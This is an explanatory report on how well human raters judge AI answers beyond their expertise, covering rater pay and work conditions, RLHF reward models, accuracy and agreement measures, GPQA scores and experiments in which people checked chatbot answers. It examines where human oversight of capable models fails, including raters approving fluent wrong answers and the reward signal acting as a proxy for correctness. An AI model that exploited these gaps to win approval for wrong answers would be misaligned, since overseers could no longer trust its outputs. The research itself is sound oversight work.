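# How accurately people judge AI answers beyond their own expertise

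## Who rates AI answers, and how their accuracy is measured

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called raters, to judge the chatbots' answers. Here, the term also includes specialists and ordinary users who vote on answers. Developers use these judgments to train and compare models, and sometimes as evidence that a model is safe to release. Many of the questions are outside the rater's knowledge.

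Suppose a rater with no chemistry degree has to pick the correct one of two AI answers to a graduate-level chemistry question. The question is how many distinct hydrogen signals the final product of a four-step synthesis would show in an NMR spectrum, which chemists use to work out a molecule's structure. One answer gives eight and the other ten. Both go through the four steps in order, name the intermediate products and sound sure. Random guessing would be right half the time, and the rater might not do much better.

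Researchers can measure raters' accuracy only where somebody already knows the answer. The verdict that a study treats as true is called its gold label. It may come from an answer key, as with GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that specialists wrote to be hard for outsiders. It can also come from automatic tests of a piece of code, or from experts who decide the answer together.

### The people and the work

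*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, employed about 1,400 raters on Google's AI products in the spring of 2025. Generalists started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually held a master's or doctoral degree, earned $20 or more an hour for the same kind of work. One of the first super raters had spent almost a decade in elementary schools. A rater's higher degree is not necessarily in the subject of the question being rated.

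OpenAI works on a larger scale, with projects that can include more than ten thousand contractors. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes one of these projects, based on leaked instructions. The contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques candidate responses. Accurate help is one of several criteria, along with a grasp of the user's intent and a clear, natural, suitably warm style.

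Some companies do match questions to specialists. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) follows Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks a model questions as a patient or doctor would, then grades its answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that experts like her write together. She works through Mercor, a firm that hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. A dermatologist there can earn up to $250 an hour, roughly fifteen times the GlobalLogic generalist's starting wage. That difference in pay would explain some of the temptation to send specialist questions to generalists.

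Google appears to have had contractors rate AI answers outside their expertise. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report on internal guidance for the GlobalLogic contractors who rated Gemini, Google's chatbot. Until then, contractors could skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in a subject such as coding or mathematics. The new guidance read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked expertise in the field. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the prompt to someone better.

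Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. People can judge some of this without knowing the subject, such as whether a table is broken or an answer addresses only half the question. But the instruction only works if raters can tell where their understanding stops, and non-specialists may not notice that they have reached that point when a false answer is fluent. Whoever averages the ratings would also have to use the notes, and Google's statement doesn't make clear whether anyone does.

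### What the ratings are for

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. In the common Bradley–Terry form, a reward model that gives two answers the scores r_A and r_B predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), and training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit raters' choices. The formula has no term for correctness, so correctness affects the scores only to the extent that raters prefer correct answers. If seven raters in ten choose a wrong answer over a right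 one, the best-fitting scores put the wrong answer 0.85 higher. Lambert therefore calls the reward signal a proxy at best.

RLHF is also no longer the only method used at this stage of training. Where a program can check the result, as with much mathematics and code, developers can reward the model for passing the check, without a human rater. Lambert sees preference training as largely about style and human preferences that are hard to quantify. Human judgments of correctness therefore matter most where no automatic check exists, which is also where raters have the least to check an answer against.

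People also use ratings to compare models. Public leaderboards rank models by users' votes between two answers, and developers run similar comparisons privately before a release. Evaluators may instead have raters judge each answer separately, then report the share that passed.

Ratings matter more in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear and aviation industries relied on safety cases long before AI developers did. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. For example, a developer might claim that a medical chatbot gives dangerous dosing advice less than once in a thousand answers, and offer as evidence that doctors read 5,000 answers and objected to none. How strongly this supports the claim depends on how many dangerous answers those doctors would have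 missed.

### Measuring a rater

A few measures recur in the experiments. The approval rate is the share of answers that raters call correct, whether or not they are. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters call correct.

The chance baseline is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 50% when choosing between two answers and 25% on a question with four options. An accuracy of 60% is therefore weak with two answers but respectable with four.

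Calibration is how closely raters' confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated rater is right about nine in ten of the verdicts they give with 90% confidence. Google's instruction to rate only the parts one understands relies on calibration, because raters can follow it only if they can tell what they know from what they are guessing.

A pairwise preference is a rater's choice of the better of two answers, which may not be a judgment of correctness. If both answers are wrong, for example, the rater might sensibly prefer the clearer one. A preference can be scored for accuracy only when one answer is right, the other is wrong, and the rater was told to choose the right one.

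Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the gold label, can be badly misleading. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 75 are right. One rater accepts everything, while another accepts 85% of the right answers and rejects 45% of the wrong ones. Both raters are 75% accurate, although only the second is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

| | Accept-all rater | Selective rater |
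|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 75 | 75 | 63.75 |
| Wrong answers rejected, of 25 | 0 | 11.25 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Approval rate | 100% | 77.5% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 55% |

Both raters are 75% accurate. The accept-all rater caught none of the 25 errors and could have given the same verdicts without reading the answers. The selective rater caught about 11 errors but also rejected about 11 right answers. Of the answers the selective rater approved, 82% are right, compared with 75% for the accept-all rater. Whether selective rating is better depends on how harmful it is to miss an error compared with rejecting a right answer. The harms may be about equal for a recipe, but not for a drug dose.

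A rater's accuracy also changes with the quality of the model, even when the rater's judgment stays the same. If the same two people rate a better model, one that gets 90 answers in 100 right, the accept-all rater scores 90% and the selective rater 81%. On a weaker model that gets half its answers right, they score 50% and 65%. A single accuracy figure therefore mixes the rater's skill with the model's quality, and it overstates the skill of credulous raters more as models improve.

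A study has to report raters' accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers, because readers can't work out those two figures from overall accuracy alone. If the study also reports the share of answers that were right, readers can calculate overall accuracy themselves.

### Agreement between raters

Gold labels are expensive, and many questions don't have one. In those cases, researchers often report how much raters agree with each other. Google Research, for instance, found that breaking a rating into simple yes-or-no items raised agreement and took less than half as long as using a longer yes-or-no list. It took the higher agreement as support for the view that the simpler scores carry a better signal.

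Frequent disagreement between raters shows that their accuracy is limited. When two raters give opposite verdicts on the same answer, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because two raters with the same misconception will agree and both be wrong.

Raters also agree partly by chance. Two raters who each mark 95% of answers correct at random will agree about 90% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with coefficients such as Cohen's kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of agreement measures, gives the formula as κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. For the two random raters, kappa is zero. Kappa doesn't correct for agreement that comes from a shared misconception, and James treats agreement as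 a context-dependent sign of reliability, not an absolute measure of quality.

A medical dataset shows that raters can agree often without being accurate. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students in training for medical professions and AI researchers read the answers section by section and marked errors. Pairs of these first-pass raters gave the same verdict about 85% of the time. But they used the "error" label in only about a tenth of their judgments, and two people assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, is 0.15. The raters were unanimous on 77% of the 1,741 sections that contained a factual claim, but they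 unanimously marked an error in only six of them.

Cecil and Freedman then had medical experts review 834 suspect sections. The raters had split on 402 of them, and GPT-5, used as an additional judge, had been alone in flagging another 389. Most of the rest were sections where the researchers had tried to induce an error and nobody had reported one. In 70% of comparisons, the expert called a section wrong that the first-pass rater had passed. The reverse happened in under 3%. With the expert's verdict as the gold label, these raters had a false positive rate of about 83%. That figure can't be generalized to all chatbot answers, because the pool consisted of sections that already looked doubtful. The result does show that a dataset with 85% agreement between raters can contain hundreds of errors that most of them passed.

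Medical experts disagreed on 19% of the 114 sections that two of them judged, so if each section has a true verdict, their average error rate on those sections was at least about 10%. Professional fact-checkers, who worked from published sources, disagreed on about a third of the sections that two of them saw. Cecil and Freedman therefore treat the second round as another view of the data rather than as the truth. Errors in the gold labels affect any false positive rate measured against them, and in medicine those errors are evidently not negligible.

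### Expertise, time and motivation

A rater can approve a wrong answer because they lack knowledge, time or interest. These causes need different remedies, but an error count doesn't show which one was responsible.

The chemistry rater lacks knowledge, so more time may not help. Adding more raters who don't know chemistry may not help either, because people who don't know a subject tend to find the same wrong answers plausible. If each non-chemist has a 40% chance of picking the right answer to a misleading question, a majority vote of eleven independent non-chemists is right only about 25% of the time. The remedy is a rater who knows chemistry, or help that makes up for not knowing it.

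Time pressure can lead a competent rater to the same wrong verdict. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* gives the account of a communications specialist who did rating work for a leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client slashed the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. A rater in that position may skip checking a claim to finish on time, even if she knows how to check it.

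Some raters don't try. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who had worked for several AI companies said they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Random choices pull accuracy towards chance but largely cancel out over many raters, while deliberately bad choices push accuracy below chance. Other contractors broke the rules by having an AI do the work, and some lost their jobs for it. Their ratings might be accurate, but they would measure the AI's judgment. These accounts are anonymous and don't show how common any of this is, though one contractor claimed to see colleagues use AI "all the time".

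In practice, raters miss errors through a mix of ignorance and inattention. Cecil and Freedman's first-pass raters included medical professionals, so ignorance can't explain all the errors they missed. Inattention probably explains some, since the answers averaged eight sections and the errors were small and surrounded by mostly correct text. An experiment meant to isolate the effect of expertise has to give raters ample time, pay them for being right, and compare people who differ in what they know.

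## Answering graduate-level questions with web access but no training in the field

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a multiple-choice science test, comes close to such an experiment. David Rein and colleagues designed it to be hard for people outside the field even with web access. Test-takers had to find the right option themselves rather than rate AI answers, so their scores indicate how much a rater could work out without the AI.

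### How GPQA works

A specialist in biology, physics or chemistry writes a question with one right option and three wrong ones. Two other specialists in the same field answer it independently. Skilled people from other fields then try it with unrestricted web access. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, describes these non-experts as people with PhDs in other sciences, so a physicist might get a chemistry question.

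Much of the difficulty comes from the wrong options, or distractors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), a paper on finding faulty test questions, notes that GPQA's distractors are meant to attract non-experts. An outsider can often rule out an absurd option, but not one that results from a natural mistake. In the NMR question from the previous section, if the right answer is eight signals, someone who overlooked a symmetry in the molecule might count ten.

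The main set has 448 questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that non-experts spent an average of over 30 minutes per question and got 34% right, against 25% for random guessing. Experts in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect. The 74% relies on hindsight, which a rater at work doesn't have, so 65% is the fairer figure to compare with the non-experts' 34%.

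If people guess at random among the four options whenever they don't know the answer, someone who knows a share k of the answers has an expected score of k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 34% then means that the non-experts knew or found 12% of the answers, and a score of 65% means that the experts knew 53%. But people who fall for a distractor do worse than random guessers. If the non-experts were right only 15% of the time when they didn't know, they must have known or found about 22% of the answers to reach 34%. On either assumption, after half an hour online they still didn't know the answer to more than three-quarters of the questions.

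It's also unclear how much of the non-experts' small advantage over chance came from the web, because all of them had web access. Some of the advantage may have come from a general scientific education. Without searching, a physicist can sometimes eliminate a chemistry option because it breaks conservation of energy.

These conditions were better than those of ordinary rating work. GlobalLogic's generalists started at $16 an hour, so half an hour on each question would cost $8, and few of those generalists would have a science PhD. They would probably score no higher than 34% on the same questions.

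### Why searching doesn't replace training

The *GPQA* page of a UK government collection of AI tests includes a sample question on which an outsider could get stuck. Given two short-lived quantum states, the reader must choose which of four energy differences is large enough to tell their energy levels apart.

A physicist knows that the energy of a short-lived state is spread over a width of roughly ħ/τ, where τ is the lifetime and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For a lifetime of a billionth of a second, the width is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one of the four options is larger than that. The calculation takes a minute, but an outsider would find it hard to realise that the lifetimes matter.

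Somebody who doesn't know the relevant physics has to search with the words in the question. A search for how to distinguish two energy levels may well lead to accurate but unhelpful pages about spectrometer resolution. The useful search term is "lifetime broadening" or "energy–time uncertainty", but anyone who can think of either has already solved most of the problem.

A searcher who finds the right topic must still work out which results apply. Some pages give the relation with ħ and others with ħ/2, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the difference matters. It doesn't here, because the options are orders of magnitude apart, but it could decide the answer if they were closer. Specialists can usually see which version fits the problem, while an outsider may take the first one they find.

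Many questions also need several steps that no single page combines. In the NMR example, the searcher can probably find a page on each of the four reactions. But each page will use its own example molecule, and the searcher has to work out what the reaction does to the molecule in the question. After an error in the second reaction, the searcher will end up counting the signals of the wrong product. If the searcher gets each of the five steps, including the count, right 70% of the time, all five will be right only 17% of the time. A specialist who gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the chain 77% of the time. Extra time online helps only if the searcher can tell which step went wrong.

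This explanation is an inference from what the questions require. The accuracy figures don't show where the non-experts' searches went wrong, and some people may have failed for other reasons, such as giving up and guessing. Records of their search terms and the pages they opened would help separate these causes. A list of the right terms might help a lot if most non-experts never reached a relevant page, but it would help much less if they reached the right pages and misapplied them.

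### How far the 34% generalises

GPQA consists of questions meant to be too hard for non-experts, but non-experts can easily look up the answers to plenty of other expert questions. For example, a pharmacist may know the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller by heart, and anyone else can find it on the packet. Non-experts with web access would presumably score far above their 34% on GPQA if they were given a random sample of the questions that people put to pharmacists, chemists or physicists. GPQA shows that some expert questions remain out of reach even after a long search, but it doesn't measure how common such questions are.

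The problem is worse for GPQA Diamond, the subset that AI developers usually report. Diamond is the smallest of the three nested sets listed in *USA*, with 198 questions; the others have 546 and 448. A question got into Diamond only if both experts answered it correctly and most of the non-experts missed it. This is a sensible way to find hard questions with reliable answers, but it makes the non-experts' score on Diamond useless as an estimate of their ability, since the questions were chosen partly because non-experts missed them.

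Pure guessing shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose three people guess at random on a thousand four-option questions, and a researcher keeps only the questions that at least two of them got wrong. The researcher will keep about 844 questions, on which the three people will average about 17%. They would seem to do worse than the 25% expected by chance, although nothing misled them. If they guessed again on the same questions, they would average about 25%.

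The selection also distorts the experts' score. The experts who checked the Diamond questions got them right almost by definition, so their score doesn't predict how a new specialist would do. Papers are not always careful about which questions a baseline covers. *USA* gives 65% and 34% as the human baselines for Diamond, while Zollicoffer and colleagues report them for the 448 questions. The UK government's page gives an expert baseline of 69.7%, which matches neither of the two usual expert figures.

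GPQA's human scores are also limited because they measure how well people find answers, while a rater judges an answer already given. The scores can't show whether judging an answer is easier or harder than finding one. It could be easier because the AI's explanation may supply search terms the outsider lacked, or harder because a fluent explanation may mislead the rater.

Judging is easier for a person who has the answer key. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), four models answered all 198 GPQA Diamond questions in their own words, without seeing the options. Two of the authors then graded the 792 responses by comparing each with the correct option. They mostly had to decide whether two statements meant the same thing, which takes much less knowledge than solving the problem. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* describes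 the more usual situation, in which there is no trusted key. Its authors took GPQA's answers as correct because non-experts can't reliably settle disputes about them.

### Models now outscore the experts

OpenAI reports a score of 96% on GPQA Diamond for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 94.3% in February, according to Beebom's *Google's Latest Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Is a Benchmark Beast*. The test has only 198 questions, so the difference between those scores is about three questions and could easily be luck. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test itself, estimates a standard error of around 2–3 percentage points for its own scores.

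A model's score also depends on its settings. In December 2025, the UK government's testers measured 92.9% for Gemini 3 Pro but only 65.2% for GPT-5.1. *VeRA* (2026), a paper on generating new versions of test questions, reports 86.4% for GPT-5.1 with its reasoning effort set to high. In the UK run, GPT-5.1 finished the whole test in about two minutes, while Gemini took 70, so GPT-5.1's low score may reflect how little reasoning it did. A developer's headline figure probably comes from a favourable setting, and the version a rater sees may be weaker.

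*VeRA* partially checks whether models do well because they saw the questions in training. Its pipeline turned the 198 Diamond questions into 871 variants, and 16 models averaged 79.3% on the originals and 79.4% on the variants. If the models had merely memorised the answers, their scores should have dropped on the variants. But language models, not specialists or a program, validated the variants' answers, so *VeRA* does not use the result as a control for familiarity. The result is mild evidence against simple memorisation, and it covers an older generation of models.

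The test can barely separate the best models now. A model that scores 96% misses about eight questions, and the answer key may be wrong on some of those. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) puts the key's accuracy between 74% and 100%. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That index no longer uses GPQA Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists as a legacy evaluation.

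On these questions, AI now does better than the non-experts who might rate it, and very probably better than most specialists. The comparison with specialists is less exact because their 65% comes from all 448 questions, while the models' scores come from the 198 in Diamond. New specialists might well score above 65% on Diamond, since it leaves out every question that one of the first experts got wrong, but they would need about 190 correct answers to match GPT-6 Astra.

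This changes what a rater can use their own knowledge for. Suppose a rater works out an answer to each question and approves the AI's answer only if the two match. Suppose also that the AI is right 96% of the time, and that the rater's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's and spread evenly across the three wrong options. The table gives the results for a rater as accurate as the non-experts and for one as accurate as the experts.

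| | Non-expert (34% right) | Expert (65% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers rejected | 66% | 35% |
| Wrong AI answers approved | 22% | 12% |
| Chance that an approved answer is right | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Chance that a rejected answer is right | 95.3% | 90.5% |

The non-expert's verdict provides almost no information about whether an answer is right. Answers this rater rejects are still right 95% of the time, hardly less often than those the rater approves. After half an hour of work per question, the non-expert's verdicts are right 36% of the time, while someone who approved every answer unread would be right 96% of the time. Even the expert's rejections are mistaken nine times out of ten, but the answers the expert rejects are more than twice as likely to be wrong as the average answer. A developer could send those answers to a second specialist.

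The assumption that mistakes are unrelated probably overstates the raters' accuracy. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it analysed. On these, weaker models generally seemed to answer almost at random, while stronger ones chose the same plausible distractor. If a distractor like that also attracts human raters, they will approve the AI's wrong answers more often than the table suggests.

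A non-expert with web access could now ask a chatbot and might well outscore the experts, but the score would measure the chatbot's ability. The chatbot's answers would not help the non-expert judge that same chatbot, and would be little help in judging another that makes the same mistakes. Without a chatbot's help, a non-expert's own answer is of little use for catching the AI's remaining errors, so they have to look for a flaw in the AI's answer.

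## Checking an answer the AI has already given

Checking an answer for flaws may take much less knowledge than working it out. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they work. If checking were always this much easier, raters could judge answers far beyond what they could produce themselves.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

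Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's research on making AI systems do what people intend, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating something is easier than producing it in many fields besides mathematics. A buyer can compare two smartphones without being able to build either, and reviewing a research paper takes far less work than writing one, even though reviewers often disagree. If he is right, people can keep giving useful feedback to AI systems that outperform them.

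John Wentworth, an independent researcher, replied in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that the mathematical examples are a biased sample. They come from NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, so they were bound to be easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone who can program can do this, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

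Leike and Wentworth can both be right, because Leike only needs checking to be easier than doing the task for the work people give to AI, and Wentworth only denies that it's easier for every task. But raters share one difficulty with the checker in Wentworth's example. The programmer can choose to write a program that obviously stops, while the checker has to work out whether a given program does. Raters likewise don't choose how the AI argues for its answer.

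Some evidence also suggests that being able to solve a problem doesn't guarantee being able to check a solution. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show that a subtly wrong solution to a programming problem was wrong, even when they could write a correct one from scratch. That work tested models, and people may differ.

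Checking an answer is easiest when something other than the rater's judgment can show whether it is correct. A rater can run a piece of code and see whether it gives the expected output. A proof-checking program can confirm every step of a proof written in a formal language. If an answer quotes a statute or a drug label, the rater can open the source and compare the words.

Each of these checks leaves part of the judgment to the rater. Running code tests only the inputs somebody thought to try. A proof checker doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the user asked. An accurate quotation may not support the conclusion, or the answer may leave out an exception in the next paragraph of the statute. Omissions are especially hard for outsiders to notice because every sentence in the answer can be true. To find the missing exception, the rater has to know or suspect that it exists,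 which already takes much of the work of producing the answer.

Having two answers to compare also helps. In the NMR example, the rater can find the step where the answers diverge and concentrate on it. This saves a lot of work, but the rater still needs to know enough chemistry to decide which answer has that step right.

### Questioning the chatbot

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on how well non-specialists check an AI's answers. In the first, 192 people recruited through the platform Prolific each answered four questions with two options. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language that few people know. Participants first gave a probability for each option based on what they already knew. They then questioned a chatbot, a version of GPT-3.5, and gave new probabilities. They were not allowed to look anything up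 elsewhere.

The instructions warned that the chatbot was usually but not always right, and suggested ways to catch errors, such as resetting the conversation and asking the same thing differently. The researchers chose each person's four questions so that the chatbot's direct answer was right on exactly three.

Participants started at 55%, slightly better than guessing, and finished at 71%. They would have scored 75% by copying the chatbot's direct answer every time.

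When the chatbot's direct answer was wrong, participants ended up with the right one in only 72 of 192 cases (37.5%), which is worse than tossing a coin. Since they were right 71% of the time overall, they must have been right about 82% of the time when the chatbot was right.

Counting all 72 successes overstates how often people found a flaw. In 20 of them, the chatbot gave the right answer during the conversation, so the participant could succeed by accepting it. Another 12 had causes such as a slip of the mouse, prior knowledge or a lucky guess after an uninformative conversation. In the remaining 40, participants got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or did both. Probing therefore worked in about a fifth of the cases where there was an error to find.

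The conversation moved participants towards the chatbot's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues measured this in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that a participant gives to the chatbot's direct answer. The log-odds rose by 1.51 on average when that answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. For someone who starts at 50%, these increases would raise the probability to 82% and 69% respectively.

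Half of the participants had first read two arguments by the chatbot, one for each option. Their log-odds moved less towards its direct answer than the other participants' did (1.07 against 1.60). They also did better on the questions it got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall accuracy showed no clear gain, at 73% with the arguments and 69% without.

A fair objection is that participants spent a median of only seven minutes on each question and had no independent source. But GPT-3.5 was weak and inconsistent by today's standards, and many of the successes depended on its contradicting itself. A model that makes the same mistake every time gives a questioner much less evidence that it is wrong.

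### Twenty minutes of research per question

In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave participants more time, higher pay and web access. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-option questions each, on the same four subjects, for $17.50 a question. For each question, participants gave a probability, read a step-by-step answer by GPT-4, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. They recorded their screens and were not allowed to use AI tools. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and participants again knew that it was right most of the time but not always.

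Participants each spent about 16 hours on research. The half who saw only GPT-4's answers averaged 74% accuracy, no better than if they had copied those answers. The other half also received six research questions per item, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer, and they averaged 73%. Specialists later reviewed the research questions for the 12 items that GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged only 39% of those questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

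Participants' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, which is the main finding of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the shorter conference version of the paper. Average confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after people read it and again after they tried to verify it, whether or not it was correct. It rose less when the answer was wrong, so the research was of some use.

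People without the extra research questions roughly doubled the odds they gave the correct option between reading GPT-4's answer and finishing the research. But this could happen even if nobody could tell right answers from wrong ones. If everyone raised the log-odds of GPT-4's answer by the same amount d on every question, the log-odds of the correct option would rise by d on the three-quarters of questions GPT-4 got right and fall by d on the rest, for an average gain of d/2.

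Given their overall accuracy of 74%, participants could have caught more of GPT-4's errors only by rejecting more of its right answers. If they accepted 90% of its right answers, they correctly answered only 26% of the items it got wrong. If they accepted 85%, they correctly answered 41% of those items. The extra research questions made no significant difference on the items that GPT-4 got wrong.

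Ten more freelancers researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They scored 73%, about the same as everyone else and much better than the non-experts did on GPQA. With two options, someone who knew or found 46% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 73%. The equivalent of that 46% on GPQA is perhaps 12% to 22%, so these questions were evidently easier to research.

With ten people, the average is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, and Recchia and colleagues didn't assign people to this group at random. Still, the ten scores varied widely. Two people scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The scores of the 106 were clustered much more closely around GPT-4's own 75%, as one would expect if people mostly accepted its answers, since anyone who copied every answer would score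 exactly 75%.

The unaided answers might also be more useful for catching errors, even though they were no more accurate, because a rater who has already read the AI's answer can no longer give an independent one. If the unaided raters' mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, comparing their answers with the AI's would flag 73% of its errors, along with 27% of its right answers. As with GPQA, shared mistakes would lower the 73% figure.

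### When the advice is almost always wrong

In both experiments, participants had to give a probability for each option. They could choose 50%, but they couldn't decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied people who could decline. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. A randomly chosen group had access to AI advice, and everyone could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

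The researchers chose questions that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In experiment 1a, participants could query it live. In the later experiments, its advice was one of three answers it had given earlier. Participants had to ask for the advice in the experiments before experiment 4, where it appeared automatically. In experiments 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. The table gives each outcome as a share of all questions.

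| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

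With AI advice, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". In experiment 3, when no money was at stake, the share of questions they answered wrongly rose from about 41% to 88%. Some of the new errors replaced an "I don't know", but others replaced correct answers, whose share fell from 28% to 11%. Access to the AI evidently led some people to give up answers they knew or could have guessed.

The effect was no smaller when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it. This matters for rating work, where the AI's answer is always on the screen. In experiment 4, participants with no money at stake scored 7%, little better than someone who copied every stored answer. Copying would score about 6%, because one of the 18 stored answers, that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, is correct under the study's answer key. Lenient marking of one or two others would raise that score a little.

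Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in experiment 2, where people were more confident but less accurate with AI. Without AI or money at stake, people rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right. With AI, average confidence was 76 and accuracy was 10%. The scale didn't explicitly ask for a probability, but how people interpreted it is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

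Payment raised accuracy slightly when AI was available, by between five and seven percentage points in each of the three experiments. When people could choose whether to ask for advice, payment also reduced their average number of requests over six questions, from 5.4 to 4.9 in experiment 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in experiment 3. Its effect on how often people declined to answer was less consistent. It made no significant difference in experiment 2, where participants read the payment rule only once. In experiments 3 and 4, where a reminder appeared with every question, people with AI declined 7% or 8% of the time rather than 1% or 2%, still far below the roughly 40% without AI under the same payments.

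Following the advice tended to lose money under that payment rule. In experiment 3, the average participant with access to AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for a participant without it. A participant who declined every question would have lost nothing. These sums are small, and larger ones might change more behaviour.

Almost none of the AI advice on the chosen questions was good, so the experiments can't show whether AI advice makes people more or less accurate in ordinary use, where it is often right. Even on these films, the newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried were frequently correct, although all of them missed the question about one character's car. The experiments also can't show whether people can tell good advice from bad. They come close to measuring what this report calls a false positive rate, but they don't measure how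 often people accept right answers.

These results also don't show that participants were foolish to trust the AI. Someone whose chatbot is usually right has good reason to expect the next answer to be right, and nobody told these participants that the questions had been chosen to make it fail. It's untested whether people decline as rarely when the advice is usually correct, though it would be odd if better advice made them decline more. Marcoccia and colleagues see no reason why the effect should be specific to films, which is plausible, but six questions about visual details are weak evidence for it.

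### How a wrong answer gets accepted

A rater's judgment of an answer depends much on how reliable they already believe the AI to be. Someone who thinks that an AI is right 75% of the time gives its answer odds of three to one. To lean towards rejecting the answer, they need evidence that is more than three times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right. If they think the AI is right 96% of the time, the evidence has to be more than 24 times as likely. An outsider often has only a vague sense that something is off, which is too weak to meet that threshold.

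Searching for evidence may then bias raters towards the AI's answer. Those who don't know a subject tend to take their search terms from the answer itself. If it mentions an exception to the rule against hearsay, they look up the exception and find that it exists, but that doesn't show it applies to the case. One of the freelancers who accepted a wrong answer about hearsay had found several exceptions that seemed to fit and no reason to prefer the other option.

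Raters also treated finding no contradiction as evidence that the AI was right. One participant quoted in Recchia and colleagues' conference paper said, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." This is partly reasonable. Suppose a search finds a contradiction 30% of the time when the AI is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. A rater who starts out 75% confident that the AI is right should rise to about 80% after finding no contradiction and drop to about 33% after finding one.

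So a rater who becomes more confident in a wrong answer hasn't necessarily made a mistake. But if a rater weighs evidence correctly, their log-odds should fall on average across all the wrong answers, because the occasional large drops outweigh the frequent small rises. With the numbers above, the average change is −0.32. The freelancers' average rose, which suggests that they gave weak support too much weight.

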